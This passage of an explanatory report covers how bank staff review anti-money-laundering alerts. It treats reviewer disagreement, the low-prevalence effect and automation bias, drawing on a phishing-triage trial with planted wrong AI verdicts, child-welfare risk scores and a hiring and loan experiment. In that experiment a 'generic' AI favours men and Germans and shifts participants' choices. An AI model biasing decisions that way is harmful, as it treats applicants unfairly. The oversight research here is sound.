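| Not suspicious | 34% | 34% |

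On average, their answers did not distinguish between the two groups. They were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 69%. Even when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 65% of the time.

The results also imply that two of the employees, picked at random, would give the same answer to a case about 56% of the time. That is only slightly more than the roughly 55% expected if each called 66% of cases suspicious at random.

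The participants' near-chance accuracy is weak evidence of how well reviewers do in a bank. A criminal conviction requires far more proof than a suspicion, so a payment can deserve a report even if the court later acquits. Some of the answers scored as wrong were therefore probably right by the standard a bank has to apply. Participants also had only a short description of each case, and couldn't look up the customer's past payments or ask for an invoice. Half of the cases had ended in a conviction, whereas reportable alerts are a small minority in a real queue.

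The standard risk indicators probably don't explain the bank staff's low score, even though they were a poor guide to these cases. Eight of the 12 cases combined a high-risk customer, product and country, and five of those eight had ended without a conviction. But the staff called these eight cases suspicious slightly less often than the other four, about 63% of the time against 72%.

The experiment is better evidence about agreement than about accuracy, because the court's verdict doesn't affect whether two employees gave the same answer. But agreement, too, might improve if the employees had a full file and a written procedure.

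*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) provides a rough comparison from medicine. Clinicians assessed computer-generated alerts about patients, and within one group, pairs of clinicians agreed on 61% to 73% of cases on one question and 66% to 75% on another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. For the bank staff in the experiment, kappa is about 0.03. Hospital alerts differ from bank alerts, but the comparison makes it more plausible that experienced people often disagree about an alert that calls for judgement, even when they have much better information than a case description.

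Such disagreement can make a re-check of closed alerts overstate the first reviewer's errors. Suppose a second reviewer, no better than the first and with independent errors, re-reads all 92,750 closed alerts in the invented queue. The second reviewer escalates 480 of the 600 reportable alerts and 5% of the 92,150 innocent ones, or about 4,610. The two reviewers therefore disagree on roughly 5,090 alerts, and the second is right on fewer than one in ten of them.

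Monzo's expert was presumably more skilled than the bank's reviewers, and eight cases in 30 (27%) is a much higher proportion than 5,090 in 92,750 (5%). Ordinary disagreement at the lower rate could therefore explain only part of the result. The expert also read only cases that reviewers had not escalated, so the re-check could find cases they should have escalated but not cases they had escalated unnecessarily.

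Detailed rules can make a firm's reviewers agree more, but whether they also make them more accurate depends on the rules. The Singapore inspections showed that a whole team can follow a bad one. In *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) polled 1,497 people who assess money-laundering risk and interviewed nine. They concluded that experts often rely heavily on their organisation's framework, sometimes instead of their own judgement, and that some fear repercussions if they depart from it. They recruited participants through LinkedIn groups and asked about their views rather than observing their work, so the study doesn't show how often this changes a decision. It does suggest that a reviewer who doubts that an alert should be closed may still follow the procedure and close it.

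### Innocent customers

Official evidence on wrong escalations is far scarcer. Monzo's expert examined cases that reviewers had not escalated, which could not include any wrong escalations, and the three sanctions penalties were for leaving accounts open. None of these investigations counted the people whom reviewers had wrongly suspected.

In an exercise completed in early 2022, Monzo reviewed 217,000 customers with certain risk factors and ended its relationship with 44,163 of them, about one in five. In 2021 it had reviewed 449 high-risk business customers, dropped 326 and moved only nine to a lower risk rating. The figures don't show how many of these decisions were mistakes, because Monzo was looking for customers who posed more risk than it would accept, and the FCA did not report how many had done anything wrong. An honest customer living abroad, for example, fell outside Monzo's policy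 of serving only people based in Britain. But if the bank had misjudged even one in 20 of the 44,163, about 2,200 people would have lost their accounts by mistake.

The experiment with bank staff comes closest to measuring how often reviewers are wrongly suspicious. The staff called 66% of the cases without a conviction suspicious, and Ogbeide and colleagues describe both staff and students as preferring a false alarm to a miss. This seems to conflict with the findings at Monzo, where the expert thought reviewers had dismissed too many alerts. One likely reason is that calling a case suspicious has no consequences in an experiment, while in a bank it creates work for the reviewer's colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many innocent customers real reviewers escalate.

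Not every wrong escalation harms the customer, either. In the invented queue, reviewers escalated 4,850 innocent alerts, about eight for every reportable one they missed. A second-level investigator may clear most of these without the customer knowing. The serious harm comes when the investigator does not clear the alert and the bank reports the customer or closes the account.

Complaints are unlikely to reveal how often reviewers get alerts wrong, and the EU's right to an explanation doesn't cover cases involving a suspicious activity report. Someone whose house sale looked like laundering may have a contract proving the sale was legitimate, but won't know that the bank needs to see it.

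## Why do reviewers miss rare true cases among many false alarms?

Some reviewers close reportable alerts because they follow a bad rule or know too little about the customer. Others may miss them because such alerts are rare. When people search for something, they miss a larger share of it when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect seems likely in a queue where about 3 alerts in 100 are reportable.

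Nobody appears to have tested the effect in a bank. Such a test would vary the share of reportable alerts in a queue and count how many of them reviewers missed. The existing evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports. How well it applies to banks depends largely on what reviewers there know about the share of alerts that are reportable and about their own mistakes.

### Tools, weapons and tumours

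Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures that stood in for X-rays of luggage. They could spend as long as they liked on each picture. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also reported "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

How often people miss a kind of target seems to depend on how rare that particular kind is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a bag-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the "ultra-rare" ones, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the ultra-rare items, which may explain part of the gap. If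 bank reviewers behave similarly, they could be good at spotting split cash deposits and still miss an unusual scheme.

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those tumours were visible.

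The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated with real patients, which would have made the difference smaller. But people may also try harder when they know someone is scoring them.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport staff also miss rare targets. The screeners checked five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they were better at detecting the objects in that set.

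### A stricter threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Suppose a reviewer rates how suspicious each alert seems on a numerical scale. Ratings average 0 for innocent alerts and 2 for reportable ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some innocent alerts seem more suspicious than some reportable ones. The reviewer needs a threshold above which to escalate.

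Here are two possible thresholds, applied to the invented queue of 3,000 reportable and 97,000 innocent alerts:

| | Threshold at 1 | Threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable alerts escalated | 84%, or about 2,520 | 50%, or 1,500 |
| Reportable alerts closed | about 480 | 1,500 |
| Innocent alerts escalated | 16%, or about 15,400 | 2.3%, or about 2,200 |

The usual measure of the ability to tell things apart is d′ ("d-prime"). It equals z(detection rate) − z(wrong escalation rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Here d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 with the threshold at 1 and 0 − (−2) = 2 with the threshold at 2. A reviewer who moves from 1 to 2 therefore becomes more reluctant to escalate but can tell alerts apart just as well. Moving back to 1 would find about 1,020 more reportable alerts but add about 13,200 wrong escalations, or 13 for each additional reportable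 alert.

A low base rate gives the reviewer a good reason to be strict. An impression of x multiplies the odds that an alert is reportable by e^(2x − 2), but those odds start at only 3 to 97. To make as many correct decisions as possible, a reviewer would escalate only alerts that were more likely reportable than not, which requires an x above about 2.74. That reviewer would be right about 97.4% of all alerts but would find only 23% of the reportable ones.

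The best threshold therefore depends on how much worse a wrong closure is than a wrong escalation. A threshold of 2 suits a bank that considers a wrong closure about four times as bad, and a threshold of 1 suits a bank that considers it about 32 times as bad. If the bank doesn't set a threshold, each reviewer chooses their own.

The experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much stricter about calling something a target, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. In most of the studies, targets made up between 2% and 5% of cases when they were rare, close to the share of bank alerts that lead to a report. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies found larger shifts,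 a common sign that journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues couldn't get usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

The theory also explains why one study appeared not to find the effect. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence made no difference to how well radiologists could tell cases apart in a laboratory. According to Evans and colleagues, a later reanalysis of the same data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, which fits a shift in threshold.

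The mammogram experiment fits this explanation less well. If the only change in the clinic had been that radiologists became stricter about what they flagged, their false alarm rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. Chance could explain some of that gap, because there were only 50 normal cases. The radiologists may also have read mammograms less accurately in a busy clinic for reasons unrelated to how rare cancer was.

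### What reviewers learn about their mistakes

In many laboratory experiments, people learn after each answer whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in those experiments than in experiments without this feedback. They warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce.

Some recent experiments found that, without feedback, people didn't miss targets more often when they were rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 who received no feedback didn't reliably miss more, but raised more false alarms instead. Cox suggests that people who seldom find a target, and never hear whether they were right, begin to suspect they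 are missing some.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals judge whether white blood cells were blasts, a possible sign of leukaemia. When the share of blasts dropped from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast, but only if they received feedback. The professionals shifted less than the novices. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, reports the same pattern.

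These results are a serious objection to applying the effect to banks, since reviewers there rarely learn whether a closed alert involved laundering. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people without feedback widened a vague category as clear examples became rare. For example, they began to call more ambiguous research proposals unethical. Since "suspicious" is also a vague category, reviewers might even call too many alerts suspicious rather than too few.

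But unlike the volunteers in these experiments, bank reviewers know that few alerts are reportable. Lyu and colleagues note that this knowledge can produce the effect without feedback. The medical professionals in their study who began without feedback were already strict when half the cells were blasts, perhaps out of habit from work. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also knew that cancer is rare.

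The feedback that bank reviewers do get is probably also one-sided, since they can hear about wrong escalations but seldom about wrong closures. In the invented queue, with the threshold at 1, about 86% of escalated alerts turn out to be innocent, so a reviewer would hear mostly about those and have good reason to become stricter about escalating. The low-prevalence effect therefore probably occurs in banks, but we can't tell from the experiments how large it is there.

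### Minutes instead of seconds

Airport screeners look at a bag for three to five seconds on average, and radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). A bank reviewer may spend many minutes on an alert, with account records and documents at hand.

The extra time should prevent some misses. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 volunteers correct their previous answer. When 2% of the displays contained a target, these volunteers missed 10% of the targets, while the others missed 31%. Many misses were therefore slips by people who had fallen into the rhythm of pressing "no". A reviewer who has to write a comment before closing an alert is less likely to slip this way. But slips can't explain every miss. In a later experiment, people had to slow down and could correct their answers,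 yet they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

The reviewer's task also differs from a baggage screener's. A screener has to find a weapon somewhere in a bag, whereas an alert already points to a customer and the reviewer has to decide what the payments mean. Judging blood cells is therefore a closer comparison than searching luggage. Still, Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory of search in which people also have a threshold for when to stop looking. In a bank, a reviewer who expects an innocent explanation may likewise close the alert before opening the invoice that would contradict it.

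Checking identity documents is a closer parallel to name screening. *You shall not pass* tested how well people notice that a face doesn't match the photo on an ID. When mismatches were rare, people accepted a larger share of them, and with comparatively high confidence. So when a reviewer closes an alert because a customer seems only to share a name with a sanctioned person, the reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to whether the alert needs a second look.

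### Tired, distrustful or rushed reviewers

Fading attention, distrust of the software and lack of time can also make reviewers miss reportable alerts. These causes need different remedies, so it matters which one is responsible.

Attention tends to fade over a long shift. Much of the classic research on this used brief signals, which people miss if they look away at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An alert does too, but a reviewer can look at a file without taking it in. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

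Wandering attention is hard to reconcile with the finding that rarity makes people stricter but no worse at telling things apart, because inattention should make them worse at it. Suppose the reviewer with a threshold of 1 closes every fifth alert without taking it in. The detection rate falls from 84% to 67%, and the wrong escalation rate from 16% to 13%. A reviewer who reached a 67% detection rate by becoming stricter would wrongly escalate only 6%. Lapses in attention should also become more common late in a shift, while rarity can affect a reviewer who has just started.

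Distrust caused by too many false alarms is often called alarm fatigue. Analysts in security operations centres, who watch computer networks for intrusions, receive large numbers of alarms, as banks do. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts.

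The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which no security event had happened, from "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. Benign triggers accounted for most of what people called false positives. Many bank alerts are of this kind. If an ice-cream stall makes ten cash deposits in two weeks, the rule has counted them correctly, and the deposits are innocent only because of the type of business. A reviewer who assumes the software made a mistake may stop reading before checking the explanation, which is what the review is for.

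Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. The company's software detected the malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the security centre in Minneapolis took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the new tool, though other explanations are possible. Their study covers analysts' opinions of alarms, not how many attacks analysts miss, and managers chose which analysts to invite. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

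If a bank's reviewers miss true cases because they distrust the alerts, they should miss more of them among alerts from rules with a bad record, even when they review other alerts carefully. The bank could then improve or remove those rules. Reviewers who require more evidence because true cases are rare would also require it for alerts from reliable rules.

Alahmadi and colleagues report that security analysts are also under constant pressure to close tickets, because some centres judge them by how many they close. Similar targets at a bank would give reviewers a reason to close alerts rather than escalate them, since an escalation usually takes longer to write up. Rushed reviewers also read less, so innocent and reportable alerts look more alike to them. If the two averages in the example were only one standard deviation apart, a reviewer who still wrongly escalated 16% of innocent alerts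 would find only 50% of the reportable ones.

The strict reviewer with a threshold of 2 also finds 50% of true cases, but wrongly escalates only 2.3% of false alarms. A bank that knew only the detection rate couldn't tell whether a reviewer was rushed and needed more time for each alert, or strict and needed a reason to escalate more.

There is almost no direct evidence on workload or fatigue among anti-money-laundering staff. Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, reviewed the literature but measured nothing themselves. One source they list on false positives and analyst workload is Alahmadi and colleagues' study of security centres. Diaz and colleagues link the failures behind the Australian bank Westpac's A$1.3 billion penalty partly to fatigue from excessive alerts. But elsewhere in the article they attribute the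 bank's 23 million breaches to poor oversight and late reporting, which reviewer fatigue wouldn't explain.

### Can anything counteract rarity?

Warnings don't seem to be enough. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically. Volunteers who had no option to correct their answers still missed 31% of targets, about as many as in the original experiment.

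*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other attempts to remove the effect. Making people wait before they answered didn't remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at. Having a second person search produced mixed results.

Bursts of known targets have worked better. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, and only a short run of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also increased false alarms, as expected if the burst lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. The airport screeners' fourth set of bags helped them in the same way, and the improvement lasted when weapons became rare again.

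Becker and colleagues found that scattering known targets through the work helped as much as presenting them in a burst. They added 50 displays with a target to 250 ordinary ones, 10% of which contained a target, and told people after each added display whether they had found the target. People found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very low.

The benefit was limited to targets like the added ones. When people searched for both a T and an O but the added displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A bank that planted only cases of split cash deposits might therefore not help its reviewers detect other kinds of laundering. To match the experiment, it would also need to plant one case for every five ordinary alerts, or 20,000 a year in the invented queue. Fewer might be enough, but Becker and colleagues didn't test that.

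Airports already do something similar. Their software projects fake weapons into X-ray images and tells the screener at once when one was fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with this system detected more threats than airports without it, although detailed performance data are secret. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. (Planted cases can also test reviewers, which comes later.)

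One remedy almost eliminates the effect in the laboratory but is hard to use at work. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. A bank could similarly ask reviewers to pick the most suspicious alert in each batch. But someone must then decide whether to escalate that alert, and Becker and colleagues report that the effect returned when people had to make this kind of second decision.

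Changing the feedback reviewers get looks more practical. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual effect and made people too ready to see cancer. A bank shouldn't exaggerate, but it could re-check closed alerts and show reviewers the reportable ones they missed, to balance the feedback they get about unnecessary escalations. Incentives may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found more of the rare targets when rewards were unequal, though rarity still affected them more than reward did. A closure target is counterproductive because it rewards wrong closures as much as right ones.

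## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes or follow them?

Reviewers sometimes catch the AI's mistakes and sometimes follow them. In the experiment closest to bank work, security analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that an AI had labelled harmless, while analysts who saw no label missed 17% of them. In an American child-welfare office, staff often overrode risk scores that a software fault had distorted. No study appears to have measured how often anti-money-laundering reviewers correct an AI's mistakes, so an estimate for banks has to rely on comparisons like these.

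### Acting on bad advice and missing what wasn't flagged

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two forms of automation bias in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. People make commission errors when they act on a wrong recommendation. For example, a reviewer might escalate an innocent house sale because the AI recommended it. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a reviewer closes the alert on ten split cash deposits because it came with a low score. Omission errors are the bigger worry here, because a wrong closure usually goes unnoticed.

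Early research found that people relied on machines both too much and too little. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tended to trust automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. But when American courts gave judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, the number of people in jail fell much less than expected, or not at all. This was largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

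De-Arteaga and colleagues think the type of task helps explain the difference. Research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, where people could in principle know the right answer, while research on distrust has mostly involved predicting what people will do. But in the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most of those that found automation bias used prediction tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. A bank therefore can't predict from the type of task alone whether its reviewers will rely on the AI too much or distrust it.

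### A score on the reviewer's screen

Gerlings and Constantiou give the most detailed account from inside a bank. Between August 2020 and August 2021, they held 23 interviews with reviewers, coordinators, developers and model validators at the European bank with the scoring model.

When the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts itself, the reviewers' workload fell by about 20%. A data scientist said the bank meant the model to be "completely invisible to investigators". Reviewers therefore had no advice to follow. The dedicated team that checked the closures was more exposed to automation bias, because the model had already closed every alert the team looked at. The model gave a score but no written reason. Gerlings and Constantiou don't report how many closures the team reversed.

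When reviewers made every decision themselves, they could see whether the model rated an alert as high, medium or low risk. One reviewer never looked at the exact numbers, but said that knowing the rating "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". This reviewer gave the example of a high rating, which seemed worth taking into account. Another worried that a low rating might bias their own decision by suggesting that the alert would probably be closed. A coordinator didn't know what the scores meant.

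Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that reviewers risk putting little effort into alerts with low scores. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews and gives no error rate. People can be wrong about what influences them, and nobody compared decisions made with and without the score. The interviews also don't show that the score's influence was harmful. If the model was usually right, spending less time on low-scoring alerts could have left more time for the others.

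The interviews also suggest how a reviewer could correct the model. One reviewer said that a manual investigation gives a broader picture of the customer, including where the person lives and shops. The model didn't have all of this information.

Diaz and colleagues note that few studies examine how money-laundering staff interact with AI. In one such study, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) ran an experiment with 52 employees of a bank in Georgia. Each did two tasks by hand and two with a language-model chatbot. The four tasks were reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching for bad press about a company, and checking the background of someone who wanted an account. Employees took 13.8 minutes per task with the chatbot and were 84% accurate, compared with 28.5 minutes and 78% by hand.

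Bagashvili didn't plant errors in the chatbot's answers or measure its accuracy alone, so the experiment can't be used to work out how often employees corrected its mistakes. They made its work worse if it would have scored 90% by itself, but corrected a good deal if it would have scored 70%. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain because the thesis describes the design inconsistently. In the abstract, one group worked with AI and another without, but elsewhere everyone did both.

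### Planted mistakes in a queue of emails

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into opening a harmful link or giving away a password). The task resembles reviewing a bank's money-laundering alerts, because most reported emails are harmless and missing a malicious one is worse than flagging a harmless one. Unlike with most laundering alerts, experts could establish the right answer for each email.

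Bono had 167 professional security analysts each sort 25 emails into malicious and not malicious. Fifty-six analysts saw the AI agent's verdict and explanation, and 52 saw neither. The other 59 got the emails in the order the agent had chosen, but without its verdicts.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to every queue, each with a plausible explanation. One was a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious email, and the other was a "malicious" verdict on a harmless email. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

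| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged malicious by analysts who saw the verdict | Judged malicious by analysts who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict corrected it 54% of the time. Without the verdict, 83% of analysts judged the same emails correctly. The false "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference, but each analyst saw only one of them, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

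Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts could still tell malicious emails from harmless ones almost as well. For the emails that the agent called harmless, d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.2 with the verdict and 1.3 without it. A "not malicious" verdict mainly made analysts want more evidence before they called an email malicious, so they missed more malicious emails but raised fewer false alarms.

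That was a reasonable response to the way Bono scored them. Analysts got four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email, because missing a malicious one does more harm. On the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, the rates in the table work out at 18.5 points for analysts who saw the verdicts and 15.7 for those who didn't. An analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading the emails would have scored 19, so the extra weight on malicious emails was slightly too low to make checking worthwhile. If a bank's AI is nearly always right when it recommends closing an alert, its reviewers face a similar incentive to agree.

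The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Analysts who saw verdicts first got the emails that the agent called malicious, so they saw the wrongly cleared email later, among 19 harmless ones. Analysts who saw nothing from the agent got their emails in random order. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the analysts with verdicts might have missed this email more often even without a misleading label. Results from the 59 analysts who had the same order but no verdicts could settle this, but Bono doesn't report how often they missed it.

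Over the whole queue, the analysts' review hardly changed the share of malicious emails found. The table implies that analysts found about 81% with the agent's verdicts and 82% without them. The agent alone, with its planted mistakes, found 80%. Analysts who saw the verdicts caught about half of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, but they dismissed 12% of those it had correctly identified. The agent had correctly identified four times as many malicious emails as it had wrongly cleared, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

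Bono concludes that people gain little from checking emails the agent marks as harmless, because they will probably accept its label. But people caught more than half of the planted misses, and a bank could value each catch at more than four points.

Bank reviewers might do better or worse than the analysts in the trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's reliance on software, and a laundering alert is usually more complex than an email. In the same literature, people relied less on software when they had to answer for their decisions, as bank reviewers do. The analysts were also using the agent for the first time, so the trial doesn't show what happens after people have seen it get things right for a year.

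### Mistakes that are easy or hard to spot

People find some AI mistakes much easier to catch than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of company greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors. Workers corrected 82% of the figures with misread digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions.

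A misread digit is like a wrong date of birth in name screening, which a reviewer can check against a passport. A figure that breaks the definitions is more like a summary that reports every payment correctly but misjudges whether the payments are suspicious. A reviewer who checks only the facts will approve that summary. But Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI suggestions, so the workers may have missed the figures that broke the definitions because the definitions were hard, not because they deferred to the AI.

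Extra work also discouraged corrections. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than the other half. If a bank's AI recommends closing an alert, the reviewer also has to do more work to disagree than to agree.

Workers who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. Their scepticism improved accuracy partly because four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. In a bank where the AI is right about most alerts, equally sceptical reviewers would mostly be rejecting correct suggestions. Neither a small bonus for the most accurate workers nor starting with three wrong suggestions in a row made a clear difference.

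The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) rarely changed their answers to match the AI's, but when they did, they were wrong slightly more often than right. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the percentage was above 25%, and 29 of those switches were right and 38 were wrong. The study reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 out of 560. This can't be compared with the 46% in the phishing trial, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI's advice was right. Time pressure didn't make the wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

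Experts may resist bad advice better than online workers do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had online workers judge matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies of experts doing their own kind of work, evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for banks, but the agent's wrong verdicts seem to have misled many of Bono's analysts, who were also professionals doing familiar work for performance pay.

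### When child-welfare staff overrode wrong scores

The strongest evidence that people can correct a machine's mistakes on the job comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. A technical fault fed some wrong inputs, often zeros, into the calculation, so the score shown was sometimes too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

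The staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the true score was higher, but about 30% otherwise. The results of the investigations supported their choices. Among the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

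Staff were less successful when the score was too high. The software marked an investigation as mandatory for the families it scored as riskiest, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. They investigated 66% of all families marked this way and 57% of those marked by mistake. So they noticed some of the errors, but still investigated these families more often than the 45% average for all calls.

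The result was almost the opposite in the phishing trial, where analysts had most trouble with false reassurance. The difference may be that the hotline staff had independent information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which contained the correct values. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but couldn't test this because they analysed past decisions rather than running an experiment.

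Reviewers who open the customer's account and see a score beside it are in a similar position to the hotline staff, but those who confirm an AI agent's write-up are not, unless they also look up what the agent left out. New reviewers may be at a further disadvantage if AI does most of the investigating before they have learned to do it themselves.

The hotline study also covers only one kind of mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs, and most of the differences were small. The study therefore shows that staff can notice errors caused by bad data, but not whether they notice when the model produces a wrong score from good data.

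A later field experiment, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), supports the more hopeful view. It randomly varied whether child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm directed them to information that complemented its own. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. They measured what happened to children, which matters more than agreement with a score, but not how often workers corrected the algorithm.

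### Distrust of good advice

People can also trust software too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it often appears after people have seen the software make a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow incorrect advice, but about as reluctant to accept correct advice.

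Banks still have reason to worry about automation bias despite that result. The comparison depends partly on how often the advice was right, since people can only reject good advice if they receive some. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss problems that the AI hasn't flagged, which is the more serious danger when reviewers close alerts.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked without AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.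 The researchers told participants that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

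The biased advice still affected decisions. Participants without AI tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI favoured men. People can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still be influenced by its bias. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment doesn't show how often people correct an AI's factual mistakes. The researchers paid participants for choosing applicants who performed well, not for treating applicants fairly, so participants had little reason to correct the generic AI's bias. But some of their comments in interviews afterwards also apply to banks. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and they complained that nobody told them whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, which reviewers of laundering alerts rarely learn either.

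### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

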